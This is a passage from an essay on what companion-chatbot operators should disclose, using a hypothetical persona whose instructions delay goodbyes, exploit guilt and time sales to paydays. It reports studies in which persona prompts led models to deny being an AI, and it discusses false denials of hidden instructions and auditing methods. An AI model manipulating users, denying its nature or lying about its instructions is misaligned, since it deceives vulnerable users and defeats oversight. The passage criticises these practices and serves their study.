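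In Mira's case, such a dashboard would need a probe for susceptibility to guilt, which someone would have to think to train. The operator would also need access to the model's internal activations, which companies that rent out models do not usually provide.

A later study, *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), looked at conclusions written in plain words. The researchers built a program that read people's own ChatGPT histories and wrote down what a language model could infer from them. These inferences were not ChatGPT's actual notes. The researchers distinguish them from the stored memories that users can read on existing memory pages. Such a page could show Mira's user the stored memory of the divorce but omit the inference about guilt.

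The 18 participants rated 215 inferences, half of which the program had picked because they seemed sensitive. Participants were generally curious rather than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman read a remark about her perseverance during a hard period of caregiving and study, and it brought back memories of the struggle.

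So a profile page can cause distress, and Mira's lonely user may be more vulnerable than these volunteers. People were less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (an average comfort rating of 1.74) than with intrusive ones they expected (3.17). Both groups were small (23 and 12 inferences), but the result suggests that operators should explain early on that they make such guesses, so that the page does not come as a shock. They could also let users open one topic at a time and delete a whole category without reading it. Withholding the page from everyone because some would find it painful would leave the guesses in use and users unable to object to them.

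Some people who disliked an inference wanted to correct it rather than delete it, and others accepted it but wanted to limit who could use it. People were fairly comfortable with the AI company using inferences to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5) but much less comfortable with advertisers using them (2.58). Mira's operator runs the conversation and sells the voice feature, so a single consent to "personalisation" would hide the difference that mattered most to these users. The page could have separate switches for letting Mira remember the divorce and for using it in sales.

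### A truthful answer when the user asks

Some users would rather not think about system prompts and profiles until something feels wrong, and then they would naturally ask Mira. Disclosure on request suits fiction well because she can stay in character until a user sincerely asks.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue for this arrangement for identity disclosure in *Disclosure by Design*. Gausen and Wallbridge work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Under the proposal, a chatbot could say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which is about its role, but would have to answer "Are you a human?" truthfully. The immersion would break only if the user chose to ask whether the chatbot was human.

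They tested how six models answered such questions in text. For each model, they combined 20 wordings of the question with 35 system prompts and repeated every combination ten times, which gave 7,000 replies per model. An AI judge counted only a clear statement as disclosure, so an evasive joke was scored as a failure.

With a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", most models admitted to being an AI almost every time. Giving the model a simple persona, a 20-year-old woman called Jane, could reduce the disclosure rate to under 50% for most of them, and telling it to stay in character reduced the rate further. When the prompt forbade the model to say it was an AI, every model complied in more than 98% of its replies. Adding an order to disclose at the start of that prompt still left the disclosure rate below 25%.

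The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which newer ones have since replaced, and each test was a single question in English. Current models may do better. But the result is worrying for companion chatbots because they are built around a persona, and the persona alone made many answers unreliable.

"Are you trying to keep me here?" is harder for a chatbot to answer than "Are you human?" A model can learn in training that it is an AI. But it can report line (b) only if the operator's software included it in the text for this conversation, and it may have no information about an offer that a separate program has scheduled for Friday. Habits from training are even harder to report. Chen and colleagues note that language models are highly unreliable at explaining their own output and often give convincing but false reasons. Mira could wrongly answer "No, I just enjoy talking to you" and still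 be sincere, in the sense that no text she was given contradicts it.

A reward model like Chai's, which favors replies that keep the conversation going, could make false denials more likely. Answering "Yes, I have been told to delay you" might well end the conversation, so the software would tend to pick a denial. An operator that promised truthful answers would have to exempt questions about the chatbot's instructions from the scoring, or have ordinary software answer them from a fixed text.

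OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules on what their models may hide from users. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, a model must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It may keep an operator's instructions confidential, but it may not lie about them, for example by denying that a system prompt exists. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 has similar rules. Claude may play a persona under another name and decline to reveal a confidential prompt, but it should acknowledge that the prompt exists if the user asks. It should not pursue hidden agendas, and operators may not use it to manipulate users against those users' interests.

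Under either set of rules, Mira could refuse to say why she keeps asking about the sister. She could honestly say, "I have instructions that I can't share," which would alert an attentive user but tell them nothing about goodbyes or paydays. The rules also mainly govern what the model does. OpenAI's ban on a model having its own agenda doesn't settle how much of the operator's agenda the user may learn. And an operator can avoid both companies' rules by choosing another model.

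A stronger rule for companions would let the operator keep the wording of its instructions secret, but not their purpose. If the user sincerely asked, Mira would have to say that she has instructions to prolong conversations, though she could still refuse to reveal her secret past. The rule would place little burden on the operator because few users ask, which is also the rule's main weakness. Smith and colleagues found that even people who had just been warned about manipulation confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than one message in twenty.

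### Inspection by regulators or auditors

An inspector can read Mira's whole file, the rules for training her and the results of the operator's internal tests. Because none of this is published, users' stories aren't spoiled, rivals cannot copy the prompt, and lonely users don't have to read blunt remarks about themselves. Inspection therefore avoids most of the objections to public disclosure, and it is the only one of the five forms that could show whether a published statement is true.

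*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, recommends safety assessments before release and a duty to report incidents afterwards. Inspectors would need more than the finished app to carry out these assessments. Salvi and colleagues note that a persuasive chatbot is hard to audit without access to its objectives, constraints and logs.

Inspectors would also have to test the product, because it may behave in ways that no document records. Suppose the operator claims that Mira no longer delays goodbyes. An inspector could say goodbye 300 times from test accounts. If Mira tried to continue the conversation after 1% of goodbyes, the chance of seeing no attempts in the test would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is below 1%, at least for users like those the inspector imitated.

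To test for targeted strategies, the inspector could create two sets of accounts with identical conversations, add "responds to guilt" to the notes in one set, and see whether Mira reproaches those accounts more often. An outsider who cannot edit the notes could not run this test.

Inspections take money and time, and they can intrude on users' privacy. Real chat logs contain some of the most intimate things people write, so inspectors should use test accounts where possible. A full audit could cost more than a one-person site like Noé Campo's earns, which is a reason to check small operators with occasional goodbye tests and save thorough inspections for large companies. Inspectors can also miss things, and a model may change within a month of passing.

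Most importantly, inspection doesn't inform the user. A regulator may know why the Friday evening offer arrived, but the person deciding whether to pay still doesn't. Inspection therefore works better as a check on other forms of disclosure than as a replacement for them.

### A notice for Mira

The following notice, for users to read before they sign up, keeps Mira's secret and discloses the rest of her file in 73 words:

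> Mira is an AI. Her story contains secrets, which you'll discover as you talk. When you say goodbye, she brings up an unfinished topic because longer chats earn us money. Mira uses notes we keep about you, including guesses such as "lonely" or "responds to guilt". We time offers for when you have money, such as after payday. Tap here to read or delete your notes, or switch these practices off.

The notice discloses that the secrets exist, so users can agree to them without learning what they are. It shows sample notes because the operator has none on someone who has not yet signed up. After sign-up, the link would lead to the user's real profile, and a short label would appear under any timed offer.

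The operator may dislike how the notice sounds. "Responds to guilt" looks bad because recording it for this purpose is hard to defend, and softer wording would not change that. The operator could instead delete the guilt notes and the goodbye instruction, which would leave less to disclose.
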